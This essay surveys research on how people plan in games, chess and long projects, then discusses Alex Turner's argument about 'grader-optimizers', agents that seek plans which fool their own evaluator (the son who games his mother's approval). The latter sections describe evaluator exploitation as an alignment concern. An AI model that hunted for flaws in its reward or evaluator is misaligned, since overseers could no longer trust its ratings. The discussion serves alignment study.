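Suppose two players take turns placing pieces on a five-by-five board, and the first to get three in a row wins. With a little thought, someone who has never played may realise that the first player has a big advantage. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied how people reach such judgments, using over 1,000 participants and 121 variants of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) with different boards and rules. In some, one player could place two pieces on the first turn. In others, only diagonal lines counted, or the player who completed a line lost.

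In the first study, 238 people read the rules of a game and saw an empty board. They estimated the chance of a draw, and the first player's chance of winning if there was no draw. With a win for the first player worth +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, the two answers give the game's expected payoff:

payoff = (1 − chance of a draw) × (2 × first player's chance of winning otherwise − 1)

Someone might expect 20% of games to end in a draw and the first player to win 75% of the rest. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, they would estimate the first player's average payoff as 0.8 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.4.

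Collins and colleagues propose that people imagine a few quick games between two sensible beginners and count how they end. In their model, the Intuitive Gamer, each imagined player looks only one move ahead. She scores every empty square by what the board would look like after she moved there, and usually picks a square with a high score. Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games*, spelled out a scoring rule in an earlier version of the study:

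value of a square = 2^(1 − d) + 2^a + 2^b

Here d is the distance from the centre of the board, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a is the length of the longest open line the move would give her. The value b is the length of the opponent's line that the move would prevent, minus 0.5. The 0.5 is subtracted because people tend to care more about attack than defence. A winning move adds 1 to a, and the 0.5 is not subtracted when the move stops the opponent from winning.

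If four in a row wins, completing a line of four earns 2^5 = 32 points, and blocking the opponent's line of four earns 16. Making a line of three earns 8, and blocking one earns about 5.7. The model's chance of picking a square is proportional to e raised to the square's value, so it is about ten times as likely to make a line of three as to block one, if the two squares are otherwise equal. A beginner could use this rule because it requires only knowing what counts as a win.

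The table shows how well different models matched people's payoff estimates. R² is the share of the variation between games that a model accounts for.

| Model | R² with people's estimates |
|---|---|
| Intuitive Gamer | 0.81 |
| Expert Gamer (searches about five moves deep, with a more elaborate scoring rule) | 0.65 |
| Monte Carlo tree search (averages the results of a great many simulated games) | 0.60 |
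| Intuitive Gamer that does not choose moves by chance | 0.53 |
| Random moves | 0.47 |

When Collins and colleagues split their participants in two, one half's estimates predicted the other's with an R² of 0.82, so the Intuitive Gamer did about as well as any model could. The Expert Gamer differs from the Intuitive Gamer in both search depth and scoring, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of depth. But when the researchers changed one part of the Intuitive Gamer at a time, deeper search alone made its estimates match the participants' less closely.

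The researchers estimated the number of imagined games at about six, based on how much people disagreed about the first player's chance of winning. Suppose the first player is equally likely to win or lose each imagined game. Someone who imagined only one game would conclude that the first player always wins or always loses. If everyone imagined six, their estimates would have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, and if everyone imagined a hundred, about 5. The actual spread was closest to what five to seven games would produce. Some of the disagreement may have come from careless answers or different ideas about how beginners play, in which case people may have imagined more games.

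There is also some direct evidence that people imagine playing games. When Zhang and colleagues gave participants a practice board, many played out games against imaginary opponents, often with poor moves, and some stopped before the game was over. Collins and colleagues found that a model that sometimes stops an imagined game early matches people about as well as one that always finishes.

With these shortcuts, the Intuitive Gamer can play a game against itself while evaluating about 500 times fewer positions than the Expert Gamer and almost 10,000 times fewer than Monte Carlo tree search. For 78 of the games, the researchers could calculate the payoff if both sides played perfectly, and people's estimates matched it with an R² of 0.62. People generally knew which player had the advantage, even if they misjudged its size.

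Perfect play is also a strict standard for judging beginners' evaluations, because beginners don't face perfect opponents. When other participants played some of the games, the Intuitive Gamer predicted the payoffs with an R² of 0.72, and earlier estimates from people who had only read the rules were about as accurate. A beginner's evaluation can therefore be wrong about perfect play and still be a good guide to her next game.

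People could also use the same imagined games to judge whether a game is worth their time. Another 246 people rated how much fun each game would be. They gave higher ratings to games that were balanced, rewarded thinking over moving at random, and lasted a moderate time. Measures of these three qualities, taken from the model's simulations, explained 57% of the variation in ratings, and the most any model could have explained was about 60%.

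### The first moves in a new game

Judging a game from its rules might need less thought than playing it, so 302 people played 1,808 matches against one another in 40 of the new games and in noughts and crosses. No one played the same game twice. On a typical move, the Intuitive Gamer gave the player's chosen square about 1.7 times the probability that the Expert Gamer did, and about twice the probability of a random choice. When the researchers described each person's moves as a mixture of the three models, the Intuitive Gamer made up more than half of the mixture for 243 of the 302 players.

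People sometimes looked more than one move ahead. Late in a game, models that search deeper matched people's play about as well as the Intuitive Gamer did. Fewer empty squares leave fewer sequences to consider, and players may also try harder when the result is near. The Intuitive Gamer also did worse on noughts and crosses, which everyone already knew, and on games where completing a line loses.

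Players could offer a draw at any time, and their opponents accepted 83 of the 142 offers. People tended to accept when their position was poor, but they were willing to play on from a slightly worse position if the game seemed fun.

The games were only partly new, since nearly everyone has tried to get pieces in a row before. Collins and colleagues leave open whether people would look just one step ahead in their first game of chess, or in an entirely unfamiliar kind of game. People who play each game only once also have little reason to think hard about it.

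### What practice changes

In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied how planning develops with practice. They used a game more complex than most laboratory tasks but simpler than chess. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 positions in which play can continue.

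Their model of a player chooses a move in four stages:

1. The player overlooks some of the patterns on the board at random, as people do when their attention lapses.
2. She scores positions by counting the remaining patterns, such as unfinished lines of four, and multiplying each count by a weight. Some random error goes into every score.
3. She searches best-first, assuming that each side will choose its best move.
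4. She prunes moves whose scores are much lower than the best one.

Suppose Black has two candidate moves, scored 2.3 and 1.8. The model starts with the first and considers three replies by White, which lead to positions worth 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2 to Black. White will choose the reply that is worst for Black, so the first move is now worth only 0.3. The second move is now the best, so the model explores it next. If Black had overlooked White's best reply, the first move would have seemed to be worth 4.8.

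In games between 40 people, the model correctly predicted about 41% of the moves not used to fit it. Removing any one of tree search, scoring by patterns or simulated lapses of attention made its predictions worse. Players took longer over moves where the model searched for longer (a correlation of 0.35). In eye-tracking recordings of ten more players, attention tended to go to the same squares as the model's search (a correlation of 0.54). Thirty observers tried to tell games between people from games between models and were right 55.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

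Van Opheusden and colleagues measure planning depth as the length of the model's best line of play for both sides. Their estimates for individual players were mostly between 4 and 6 moves, or two to three by each player. A full search of the first five moves would cover 36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32 sequences, or about 45 million. A player who considered only three moves at each step would cover 243 sequences.

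These estimates are higher than those from earlier studies and than players themselves report. The researchers give two reasons for caution. The random errors in the scores add up along a line of play, so a person with a depth of five may have a definite plan for the first few moves and only a rough idea of the rest. The model also stops searching at random times, so it often continues when more search would not change its decision, whereas people stop more sensibly. When the researchers gave the model a better stopping rule, the estimated depth fell. They could not determine from people's moves exactly when people stop, so the true depth is uncertain. Stronger players looked deeper under every stopping rule the researchers tried.

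In a learning experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents in five sessions, and their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use to rate one another. A player who is 90 points stronger than her opponent should score about 63% against him. Estimated depth rose by about one move over the same period. The researchers calculated where the improvement came from:

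| Source of the change | Elo points |
|---|---|
| Overlooking fewer patterns | +46 |
| Looking further ahead | +36 |
| Changes in how players weighted the patterns | −7 |
| Not attributed | about +15 |

The two large gains have standard errors of 12 and 11 points, so the experiment does not show that attention mattered more than depth. Together, the three measures explained 57% of the differences in playing strength.

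Another 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. With 20 seconds they looked about 0.6 moves further ahead than with 5, which supports the idea that the depth measure reflects how much someone is thinking. But they did not play any better. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns with 20 seconds, which cancelled out the benefit of looking further ahead. That explanation came after the result, and nobody has tested it separately.

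The researchers also analysed 1,000 users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games in their spare time. Like the laboratory players, they became stronger, looked further ahead and overlooked fewer patterns as they played. Unlike the laboratory players, they also improved their weights, which had started out worse. The sample excludes people who gave up after a few games, so it shows how planning changes in people who enjoyed the game enough to continue.

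Players in the laboratory and on the app already had an estimated depth of about five moves in their first sessions, so the gap between the two studies doesn't show that practice extends lookahead from one move to five. Some of the gap may reflect learning, since a first session contains many games and the players of Collins and colleagues had only one round of each game. Much of it probably comes from the models. One allows a single step of lookahead by design, and the other counts moves that a player has considered only loosely. The evidence that practice deepens search comes from comparing players using the same model.

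### Why experts see further, and when they stop to think

Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about whether strong chess players search better or recognize positions better. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe how the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud in 1946 and found no difference in search between stronger and weaker players. Stronger players could, however, rebuild a position from memory more accurately. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon added scrambled positions to the memory test, and players rebuilt the legal ones better. Chase and Simon concluded that people store chess positions as familiar groups of pieces, called chunks. Some later studies found that experts also search more deeply.

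The four-in-a-row experiments suggest that recognizing patterns and looking ahead are connected. When van Opheusden and colleagues asked players to rebuild positions from memory, the stronger players were better specifically at recalling the patterns that the researchers' model uses to score a position. Someone who takes in those patterns quickly can evaluate more positions in the same time, and so look further ahead.

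Chess is too complicated for a model like the one for four-in-a-row, and Kuperwajs and colleagues say that there is still no theory of how people plan in it step by step. But online games record how long players think. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed over 12 million games from the website Lichess to find out whether players spend their time where it helps most. They used a chess program, Stockfish, to calculate the benefit of thinking in each position:

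benefit = value of the best move − value of the move that looks best at a glance

The benefit of thinking about a chess move is how much more likely the player is to win with the best move than with the move that looks best at a glance. The move that looks best at a glance is the one the chess engine Stockfish prefers when it looks one move ahead. Stockfish then looks fifteen moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, to find the best move and estimate the chance of winning with each of the two. In one position, taking a pawn with the queen looks best at a glance, but it lets White sacrifice a rook and force checkmate. Moving the queen elsewhere prevents this, so the benefit of thinking is large. The benefit is zero when the move that looks best at a glance is also the best move.

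In all eleven kinds of game, from one-minute games to those with half an hour for each player, people thought longer when the benefit of thinking was larger. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds longer on a move when thinking could raise their chance of winning by 40 percentage points than when it could not raise it. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. The link between benefit and thinking time was stronger among better players.

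A player cannot know how much thinking will help until she has done it, but she may sense that some moves are hard to judge. Suppose she estimates at a glance that one move gives her a 55% chance of winning and another 50%, each with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Working out the true values would raise her chance of winning by only about a quarter of a point on average, because the first move is probably better anyway. If each standard error were 20 points, the average gain would be about 9 points.

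Russek and colleagues calculated this expected benefit for each position, and it explained more of the differences in thinking time. Players thought for longer when the moves were hard to judge, even if the obvious move turned out to be the best. However, the researchers estimated the uncertainty by comparing Stockfish's quick and deep evaluations, and players had no access to the deep one. The calculation is therefore a proxy for the players' own uncertainty, which the researchers did not measure.

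Within a single player's game, the correlation between thinking time and the benefit of more thought was only about 0.1 to 0.2, so most of the variation in thinking time has other causes. The researchers do not specify how players recognise the positions that deserve more thought. Over millions of games, though, it is clear that when people can't think deeply about every move, they tend to save their time for the moves that need it.

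### When the future is hard to predict

A chess piece always goes where the player puts it, but actions outside games often have unexpected results, which makes long plans less useful. If each step of the teacher's journey goes as expected 90% of the time, a plan for the fifth step has a 66% chance of applying when she gets there, because the four steps before it must all go as expected. At 60% per step, the chance is 13%.

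People plan less in unpredictable situations. In *Uncertainty affects planning effort, but not plans*, Lei and Ma (2024) had participants collect rewards and varied how reliable the announced rewards were, from completely to not at all. As the rewards became less reliable, participants planned less and made their first move sooner. They responded similarly when they were uncertain where their actions would lead. *Human planning in stochastic environments* reports the same pattern for three kinds of unpredictability, in how reliable rewards are, how quickly things change and how much control people have.

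Planning less can be sensible when looking ahead gives unreliable information. In the last section's example, the teacher could gain up to 3.75 points by looking at one unexamined route. If the number she sees is right only half the time and is otherwise another random draw, she can gain at most 1.875 points, so a look that takes 2 points' worth of effort is no longer worthwhile.

But Lei and Ma found that participants' plans did not allow for the unreliability, which the researchers describe as suboptimal. Suppose one route takes 60 minutes but has a 30% chance of a missed connection that adds 50 more, so it takes 75 minutes on average. A second route always takes 70. Someone who plans as if the timetable were certain will choose the first route, and putting less effort into planning will not correct the mistake. She would need to include the chance of missing the connection when she compares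 the routes.

AI agents can also learn to plan sparingly. In *When to Plan* (2026), a program that learned when to plan cut long planning from roughly 20% to 5% of its choices as its actions became less predictable.

### Projects that last weeks or years

No experiment described so far has followed anyone through a plan as long as the two years the teacher would need to turn a disused classroom into a library. Kuperwajs and colleagues note that most laboratory tasks are simple, quick to learn and of little interest to the people who do them. They list as open questions whether the results hold in less controlled settings and whether the patterns in four-in-a-row and chess apply to other kinds of planning.

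A depth of four to six moves does not correspond to a fixed length of time. Five steps take the teacher to the end of the week if they are tasks like phoning a joiner and measuring a wall, but to the opening day if they are getting permission, raising the money, building the shelves, buying the books and training the volunteers. How far ahead she can see therefore depends heavily on the size of her steps, which depends on her subgoals. Large steps are also less predictable, which is a reason not to plan the volunteers' rota in the first month.

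Games may also understate what people can do, because real surroundings repeat themselves. *Cognitive maps are generative programs* (2025) points out that people usually plan in settings with a predictable structure, such as street networks, while classic experiments often remove that structure to isolate what they measure. It proposes that people remember a place as a set of repeating parts and reuse the plan for each part when it recurs. If the library has eight identical bays of shelves, for example, the teacher needs to work out only one of them. This account predicted how people planned in structured settings, which models that ignored the structure could not do.

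People can also use *opportunistic planning* for a long project, starting with a partial plan and adding to it as chances arise. Seven errands can go in 5,040 different orders, but someone who always goes to the nearest remaining errand considers only seven places, then six, and so on, or 28 in all. She can also respond to what she sees on the way, such as a short queue at the post office. However, the nearest errand is not always the most urgent, and the furthest shop may have closed by the time she reaches it.

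In *incremental planning*, a person starts from the current situation and considers only small changes. Suppose a school's timetable has ten features with three possible settings each. There are 59,049 possible timetables, but only 20 differ from the current one in a single feature. Small changes are also easier to evaluate, since most of the result is already familiar. But if longer lessons and a different lunch break would help only together, someone who tries one change at a time will reject both. Allowing two changes at once would add 180 timetables to consider.

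Both methods look well suited to long projects, but we can't learn from board games how often people use them or how well they work. In four-in-a-row, each game starts with an empty board, and players must make a new decision after every reply from their opponent. A player with a loose plan may well make the same moves as one with no plan.

Board games leave out other parts of long projects too. In a game, the rules define every legal move, the whole board is visible and the goal stays the same. The teacher has to think of her own options without knowing next year's budget, and she may decide halfway through that the school needs a computer room more than a library. The library project also depends on luck and on several people working together, but Van Opheusden and colleagues limit their model to two-player games without chance events, and Collins and colleagues say that cooperation needs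 separate study.

Collins and colleagues speculate that scientists might use a few quick simulations to decide which problem to work on next, much as people do when they judge a new game. They call this an open question. A scientist would first need some idea of how research on the problem would go, and research may have no equivalent of simple rules of thumb for games, such as making a line longer.

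People also learn far more quickly from games than from projects. Each of the app users finished at least a hundred games and saw a result every time, so a player who overrated a pattern had many chances to notice. The teacher will build only one library. If she overrates the demand for a reading corner, she may not find out for two years, and even then she'll struggle to tell the effects of that mistake from those of a smaller budget or a new head teacher. In the meantime she has to rely on her own estimates, including how long the work will take, which people tend to underestimate (the *planning fallacy*).

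## Do people exploit their own evaluations?

Suppose the teacher expects her library to take one year and it takes two. She may have misjudged the work, or she may have let herself believe the shorter estimate because she wanted to get started. Only in the second case would she be exploiting her own evaluation, since she would have favoured the estimate because it made the plan look better.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in a series of essays in 2022 that people do not normally exploit their own evaluations, because they rate a few plans and choose the best without making high ratings their goal. If he thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, he is using his sense of fun to choose a day out. If his only goal were instead to carry out whichever plan he would rate as most fun, he would have a reason to hunt for odd plans that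 his sense of fun overrated.

### Two children and their mother's approval

Turner's main example, which he returns to in *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, is a mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school. If she could choose what he cares about, she could make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work and good behaviour.

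At first the two versions of the boy act alike, and the mother relaxes. But the second boy chooses plans by imagining how she would rate them, and as he understands her better he finds ways to raise the rating that have nothing to do with work. For example, she has a crush on his gym teacher, so she rates plans that keep him near the gym slightly higher. Turner imagines that a boy with enough insight might find a strange scribble on a blackboard that raises her rating from 8 or 9 to 10 million. The first boy has no reason to look for such a scribble, because it would not help him work hard.

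Turner calls an agent like the second boy a *grader-optimizer*. He uses "grader" for anything that scores plans, including the planner's own judgement, so a person who exploits her own evaluation is also a grader-optimizer.

He also tells what he calls a speculative story about how the first boy might think. The boy arrives at school and his friends start talking about a video game. He predicts that if he stays he will daydream in his maths class and learn less, so he looks for an excuse to leave and asks a classmate about a homework problem. The boy cares about how much he will learn, and never considers how he will later judge his own diligence.

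On this account, a value is an influence on decisions, and people don't try to maximize it. Turner describes a person's liking for sweets as thousands of small tendencies, such as reaching for a sweet in plain view or planning to get some when hungry. Someone who lost one of these, perhaps the tendency to salivate at the word, would still like sweets. A pupil who cares a little more about grades may practise exam tricks, while one who cares a little more about learning may forget a quiz because she is reading extra physics. Both will probably do well at school. If either pupil instead searched every possible plan for the one they rated highest, a single bad flaw in their ratings could determine which plan they chose.

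People can also apply their values to their own thinking. Turner's example is a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he is in one particular holiday home. If he knows this, he will stay away from the house and try to change. Similarly, a person who knows what tends to mislead her has a reason to avoid it, because being misled would get her less of what she wants. She will still make mistakes, but Turner points out that "a small error is not the same as a maximal error", and she is not searching for the largest one.

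### What separates the two children

The distinction is clear in the story but hard to define. Turner had sketched a simple planner that seeks diamonds. It starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five possible changes, adopts the first one it predicts will yield more diamonds, and repeats until it finds no improvement. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who discussed the essays with Turner at length, asked why this did not count as aiming at a high rating, since every step raises the plan's rating.

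Turner admitted that he was "somewhat confused" about exactly what separates exploiting an evaluation from ordinary planning, and said he had relied on examples for that reason. He offered two descriptions of an agent that exploits its evaluation, but thought neither was good enough. In the first, the agent decides mainly by what the evaluation will be, and tries to make it as high as possible. In the second, the agent's plans are about the rating, whereas an ordinary planner uses the rating only to favour or reject a plan. He insisted, however, that improving a plan step by step is very different from finding the plan with the highest rating anywhere.

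Shah considered two further ways to define an exploiter. One was someone who thinks about her own evaluation while she plans, but a careful person does that too, to protect her judgement from errors. The other was someone who approves of having her evaluation fooled. The second boy is content to win his mother's approval with a scribble, while the first boy would reject that plan as soon as he considered it. Shah thought this definition could be made to work but doubted that it supported all of Turner's conclusions, and Turner did not accept it.

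Another commenter separated two claims that are easy to confuse:

- People do what seems to them to be a good idea.
- People think about how to get the feeling that something is a good idea, and do whatever will produce it.

The first is close to true by definition, because any choice can be described that way. The second describes a kind of hedonist and is false of most people most of the time. Turner disagreed with none of this, and his claim about people is best read as a denial of the second.

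When a person is the only judge of her own plans, it is not obvious what counts as an error. Vivek Hebbar, another critic, suggested that in evaluating plans she is trying to approximate what she would ideally want. She can then judge methods of planning as well as plans. If she considers imagining every possible plan and taking the one she rates highest, she will realise that some bad plans would fool her, and she will reject the method. Turner replied that people have no hidden ideal that their ordinary motives approximate. A different commenter offered a simpler standard, comparing a person's judgement beforehand with her judgement afterwards. If someone persuades her that she will like coffee and she then finds it disgusting, her first judgement was an error. This standard needs no ideal, but it fails if she never finds out how things went or remembers the choice as better than it was.

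This implies two observable differences between people. One is whether they correct a mistake that raises the score, which was also the difference between the teacher and her neighbour. The other is how they would respond if a stranger offered to reveal the plan they would rate highest. The second boy would want it badly. Turner thinks an ordinary person would be curious about the plan but would not particularly want to carry it out.

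### Overrating without trying to

A person can choose badly overrated plans without being anything like the second boy. The optimizer's curse is enough, and its size is easy to calculate. Suppose that for each option

estimate = worth + error

where worth and error are independent, each follows a bell curve centred on zero, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. Since worth and error vary equally, an option with an estimate of 2 owes, on average, 1 to its worth and 1 to a lucky error. The same holds for the option with the highest estimate, so half of its apparent advantage is error.

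The highest of n draws from a standard bell curve averages 0.85 for three draws, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand. Multiplying these by 1.41 gives the average highest estimate. On average, half of that estimate is the option's real worth and half is overrating.

| Options compared | Highest estimate | Its real worth | Overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
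| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Someone who compares a thousand options ends up with a much better one than someone who compares three, but is also much more disappointed by it. The extra search is still worthwhile in this case, as long as it takes little effort.

That depends on the errors being of moderate size. Suppose instead that a person judges 99% of options exactly right, but the other 1% seem to her to be worth 10, whatever they are really worth. If her list contains one of these, she will choose it, and its expected worth is zero, the average for all options. Otherwise, she will choose the best option on the list. With n options, the expected worth of her choice is therefore 0.99^n multiplied by the expected worth of the best of n options.

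| Options compared | Chance that one fools her | Average worth of her choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 0.82 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.39 |
| 20 | 18% | 1.53 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | about 0 |

She does best with a list of just over twenty options. Searching further makes her choice worse, and with a thousand options she does no better than picking at random. Someone with three options still runs a small risk of being fooled.

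Improving a plan a little at a time doesn't avoid the problem either. If the worth of a proposed change and the error in judging it vary as in the first example, about a quarter of the changes that look like improvements will make the plan worse. The teacher who keeps adjusting her library plan will still improve it on the whole.

The decision theorists who named the curse also proposed a remedy. Before choosing, the planner reduces each estimate according to how unreliable it is. In the first example she would halve every figure, which would leave her choice the same but spare her the disappointment. When some estimates are more reliable than others, the choice can change too. Suppose the teacher rates one flat at 3 from photographs, with a typical error of 3, and another at 2 after a long visit, with a typical error of 0.5. The first estimate shrinks to a tenth of its size, or 0.3, and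 the second to four-fifths, or 1.6, so she should take the flat she visited.

But she has to know how much flats vary and how large her errors are. Turner points out that if she is badly wrong about either, a wide enough search will tend to find the options where that mistake matters most. He accepts that nobody can escape the curse entirely. For example, if he is in a bad mood while considering the second of three research directions, he may wrongly pass it over, but he does not expect that mistake to be a disaster.

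Since honest planners overrate their choices too, the evidence on exploitation has to come from what people do with errors they could have noticed.

### Signs that people check their own ratings

Some planning experiments are relevant here, though they had other purposes. In the dinner experiment by Morris and colleagues, people mostly thought of foods they generally liked but chose by what suited that evening. They used the more accurate judgement rather than the more favourable one. A person who wanted only to choose something with a high rating could have gone by general liking.

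The chess players that Russek and colleagues studied spent longer on a move when a quick judgement was likely to be wrong. Someone who wanted only a high rating for their move would have less reason to check, because the move that looks best at a glance is overrated on average (the optimizer's curse) and a closer look tends to lower its rating. But chess players who deceive themselves about a move suffer for it within minutes, so these players had a strong reason to be accurate. People may be less careful when nothing corrects them.

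Other mistakes seem to be simple errors. Lei and Ma's participants did not allow for unreliable rewards when planning, and many of the subway travellers in the experiment by Tomov and colleagues took the longer way round with the map in front of them. Neither mistake made the plan more pleasant to think about. The volunteers in the study by Huys and colleagues even made the opposite mistake, because they stopped thinking ahead at a large loss and so underrated routes that led through it.

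All of these tasks were short, and most had low stakes. People have more reason to deceive themselves about their jobs, their health and the projects they care about.

### Projects that run late

The planning fallacy is the best-known case of people evaluating their own plans too favourably. They tend to underestimate how long their tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks took longer than expected. For example, a student who has handed in every essay at the last minute may still expect to finish the next one early.

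Much of this can happen without a motive. The teacher imagines the library step by step: permission, money, a joiner, shelves, books and volunteers. Each stage takes two months if all goes well, so her plan takes twelve. If each stage also has an independent 40% chance of a setback that adds five months, the average total is 24 months, and the chance of no setbacks is less than 5%. Her mistake is to assume the most likely outcome at each stage and treat the result as a forecast for the whole project.

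When people choose the plan with the best forecast, that forecast is likely to be too optimistic. Suppose ten joiners would each need twelve weeks, and their quotes are honest but typically two weeks too high or too low. The quickest quote will be about nine weeks on average, so the teacher who accepts it will wait about three weeks longer than she expected.

She could correct for both by asking how long other school libraries took. If she knows of ten such projects that each took about two years, and still writes "one year" in her plan, she has ignored evidence that would have lowered the plan's rating. That could still be an honest mistake. People often focus on the details of their own project, so other people's delays seem not to apply to it. She may believe that the last school's library was late because its joiner fell ill, and expect no such delay because her own joiner is healthy.

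To find out whether she is steering the estimate, we could change what she gains from it. If she writes "one year" in her application to the head teacher but "two years" in a private bet with a friend, she knows the better figure and is misleading the head teacher rather than herself. If she writes "one year" in both and loses the bet, she has fooled herself. We would then need to check whether she is just as optimistic about a project she doesn't want to start. If she is, that would suggest a fault in how she forecasts. If she isn't, that would suggest her wishes affected the forecast.

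But a wish can affect a forecast without making the person search for high forecasts. The first boy's wish to do well might make him too hopeful about a test. He would be exploiting his evaluation if he chose his revision plan because it made him hopeful, while knowing or suspecting that it would not work. Finishing a task late seldom shows that someone did this, so the planning fallacy is mostly evidence that people are misled.

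### Conclusions that people would like to reach

Psychologists call it *motivated reasoning* when a person's wishes affect the conclusion she reaches. She may accept a welcome argument after a quick look and search an unwelcome one for faults. The effect seems to have limits, since people usually need reasons that they themselves find convincing.

A person can get such reasons without believing anything false. Suppose the teacher has fallen for a flat by the sea that is no better than average, and any friend she asks is equally likely to approve or disapprove. If she asks one friend, she has a 50% chance of hearing approval. If she asks up to three and stops as soon as one approves, the chance rises to 87.5%. Every opinion is honest, but her rule for when to stop asking favours the flat. She may not notice, because it feels natural to seek another opinion after a friend disapproves but not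 after one approves.

This comes much closer to exploitation, because people look for support and stop when the rating is high enough. The neighbour who visited the flat above the bar in the morning did the same thing, except that she was aware of it.

Turner accepts that such cases occur and explains them as one motive persuading another. In his example, a person wants a gold laptop and also wants to help people. Her wish for luxury leads her to dwell on how the purchase would support the economy, so the plan also appeals to her wish to help. In his terms, the plan has been shaped to appeal to the altruistic motive, and that motive errs, but neither motive fools itself. He expects this to disappear in an agent clever enough to settle the conflict among its motives openly.

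The reply explains why the teacher can both make a mistake and be its victim, but it also concedes that her evaluation of the laptop contains an error and that something in her is seeking it out. If exploitation by a motive counts as exploitation by the person, people do sometimes exploit their own evaluations. Turner's original claim still holds in a narrower form, that no motive aims to fool itself.

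That narrower claim is hard to test, because nobody can observe a motive separately from the person. Almost any case of self-deception can be made to fit it by naming a second motive afterwards. Someone who wanted only the rating would be stronger evidence against it. Turner himself describes such a person, Bill, who has always wanted to believe that he owns real diamonds and doesn't care whether he does, so he studies psychology and neuroscience to learn how to delude himself. Turner contrasts him with another Bill, whose diamonds have vanished from a workshop and who is deciding how to use his time to get them back. Most people who value something are far more like the second Bill. But someone who rereads only the good reviews of a car she has already bought may be a little like the first, because the reviews can no longer help her choose.

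### News that people would rather not have

If the teacher cares about how good her flat will be, free, accurate information cannot make her choice worse on average, because she can always ignore it. Suppose a flat is worth +10 to her if the roof is sound, which she thinks is 70% likely, and −20 if it is rotten. Without a survey, taking the flat is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1 on average, so she takes it. With a free survey, she would take it only if the roof were sound, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = +7 on average. Refusing the survey therefore loses her 6 points on average.

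Yet some people avoid medical tests or leave bank statements unopened. Economists call this *information avoidance*, and usually reserve the term for people who know the information exists and would decline it even if it were free. The term doesn't cover people who go without a survey only because they have never heard of surveys or cannot afford one.

Refusing a survey is more revealing than a late library. If the teacher really believes the roof is 70% likely to be sound, she can't expect a survey to lower her rating of the flat on average. The rating would rise to +10 seven times in ten and fall to −20 the other three, which averages out at the +1 she started with. She has a reason to protect her rating only if she already suspects that 70% is too high. A person who suspects an error in her own judgement and avoids finding it is behaving like the neighbour with the scoring sheet.

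There are innocent reasons to refuse, however. Bad news may hurt more than good news pleases, so the survey may make her feel worse on average even if her estimate is fair. The information may also be useless. If she has already signed the lease and can't leave, learning that the roof is rotten would only change her mood. A person who declines a test for an incurable disease may understand that peace of mind isn't health and still judge, accurately, that she'll be happier without the result.

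Avoidance can also protect good judgement. A person who knows that skilful salesmen easily sway her may refuse to hear a sales talk, much as the man in Turner's example keeps away from the holiday home. From outside, she looks like the teacher who refuses the survey. The cases differ in whether the thing avoided would have made the person's evaluation more accurate, as the survey would have, or less accurate, as the sales talk probably would have.

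People sometimes refuse information that is reliable, free and could still change what they do. This is the strongest everyday evidence that they sometimes protect a high rating at the expense of the thing rated. The neighbour does this too, but she also looks for flats that her sheet overrates. Someone who leaves a bank statement unopened is protecting one comfortable belief, but doesn't usually go on to choose new investments because it would be comfortable to believe in them.

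### People who want the best

People who won't settle for a good option while a better one might exist should be the most likely to aim for high ratings. Psychologists call them *maximizers* and contrast them with *satisficers*. Research on graduates looking for work has linked maximizing to better-paid jobs but less satisfaction.

This result would be odd if people were pursuing their own ratings, because they end up with something better and rate it lower. It is what the optimizer's curse would lead us to expect if they search widely for a good job and judge the jobs imperfectly. Both people in the first table were trying only to find a good option. The one who compared a thousand options got one worth 2.29 and was disappointed by 2.29, while the one who compared three got one worth 0.60 and was disappointed by 0.60.

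Other explanations are at least as plausible. A maximizer considers more jobs, so she has more lost alternatives to regret. She may compare herself with better-paid friends. Some people may also search harder because they are already hard to please, so the search would not be what makes them dissatisfied. Nobody assigned the graduates to search widely or narrowly, so their results cannot separate these explanations. Salary is also a poor measure of job quality, and a maximizer who chose her job for the salary may have good reason to be less happy in it.

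On all of these explanations, though, the maximizer is trying to get a good job. If she were trying to get a high rating, there would be easier ways, such as reading about fewer vacancies, not comparing herself with her friends or telling herself, as some satisfied people do, that she never wanted the other job. The satisficer has habits that keep her ratings high after a choice, but she has them to save time.

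### Does a short list protect anyone?

Turner's account is reassuring largely because people consider so few plans. He says he seldom thinks of more than three. Shah objected that this does not make planning safe by itself. Two or three plans are not a random sample of all possible plans, so we have to ask how they were chosen.

The curse shows why he is right. If a website ranks a thousand flats by a flawed score and the teacher judges the top three by the same score, she will overrate her choice by 2.29, just as if she had compared all thousand herself. If she instead visits the top flat and judges it afresh, with independent errors, her new impression will be right on average, and she will have a flat worth 2.29. The second look protects her, and the short list helps only because it leaves her time to take one.

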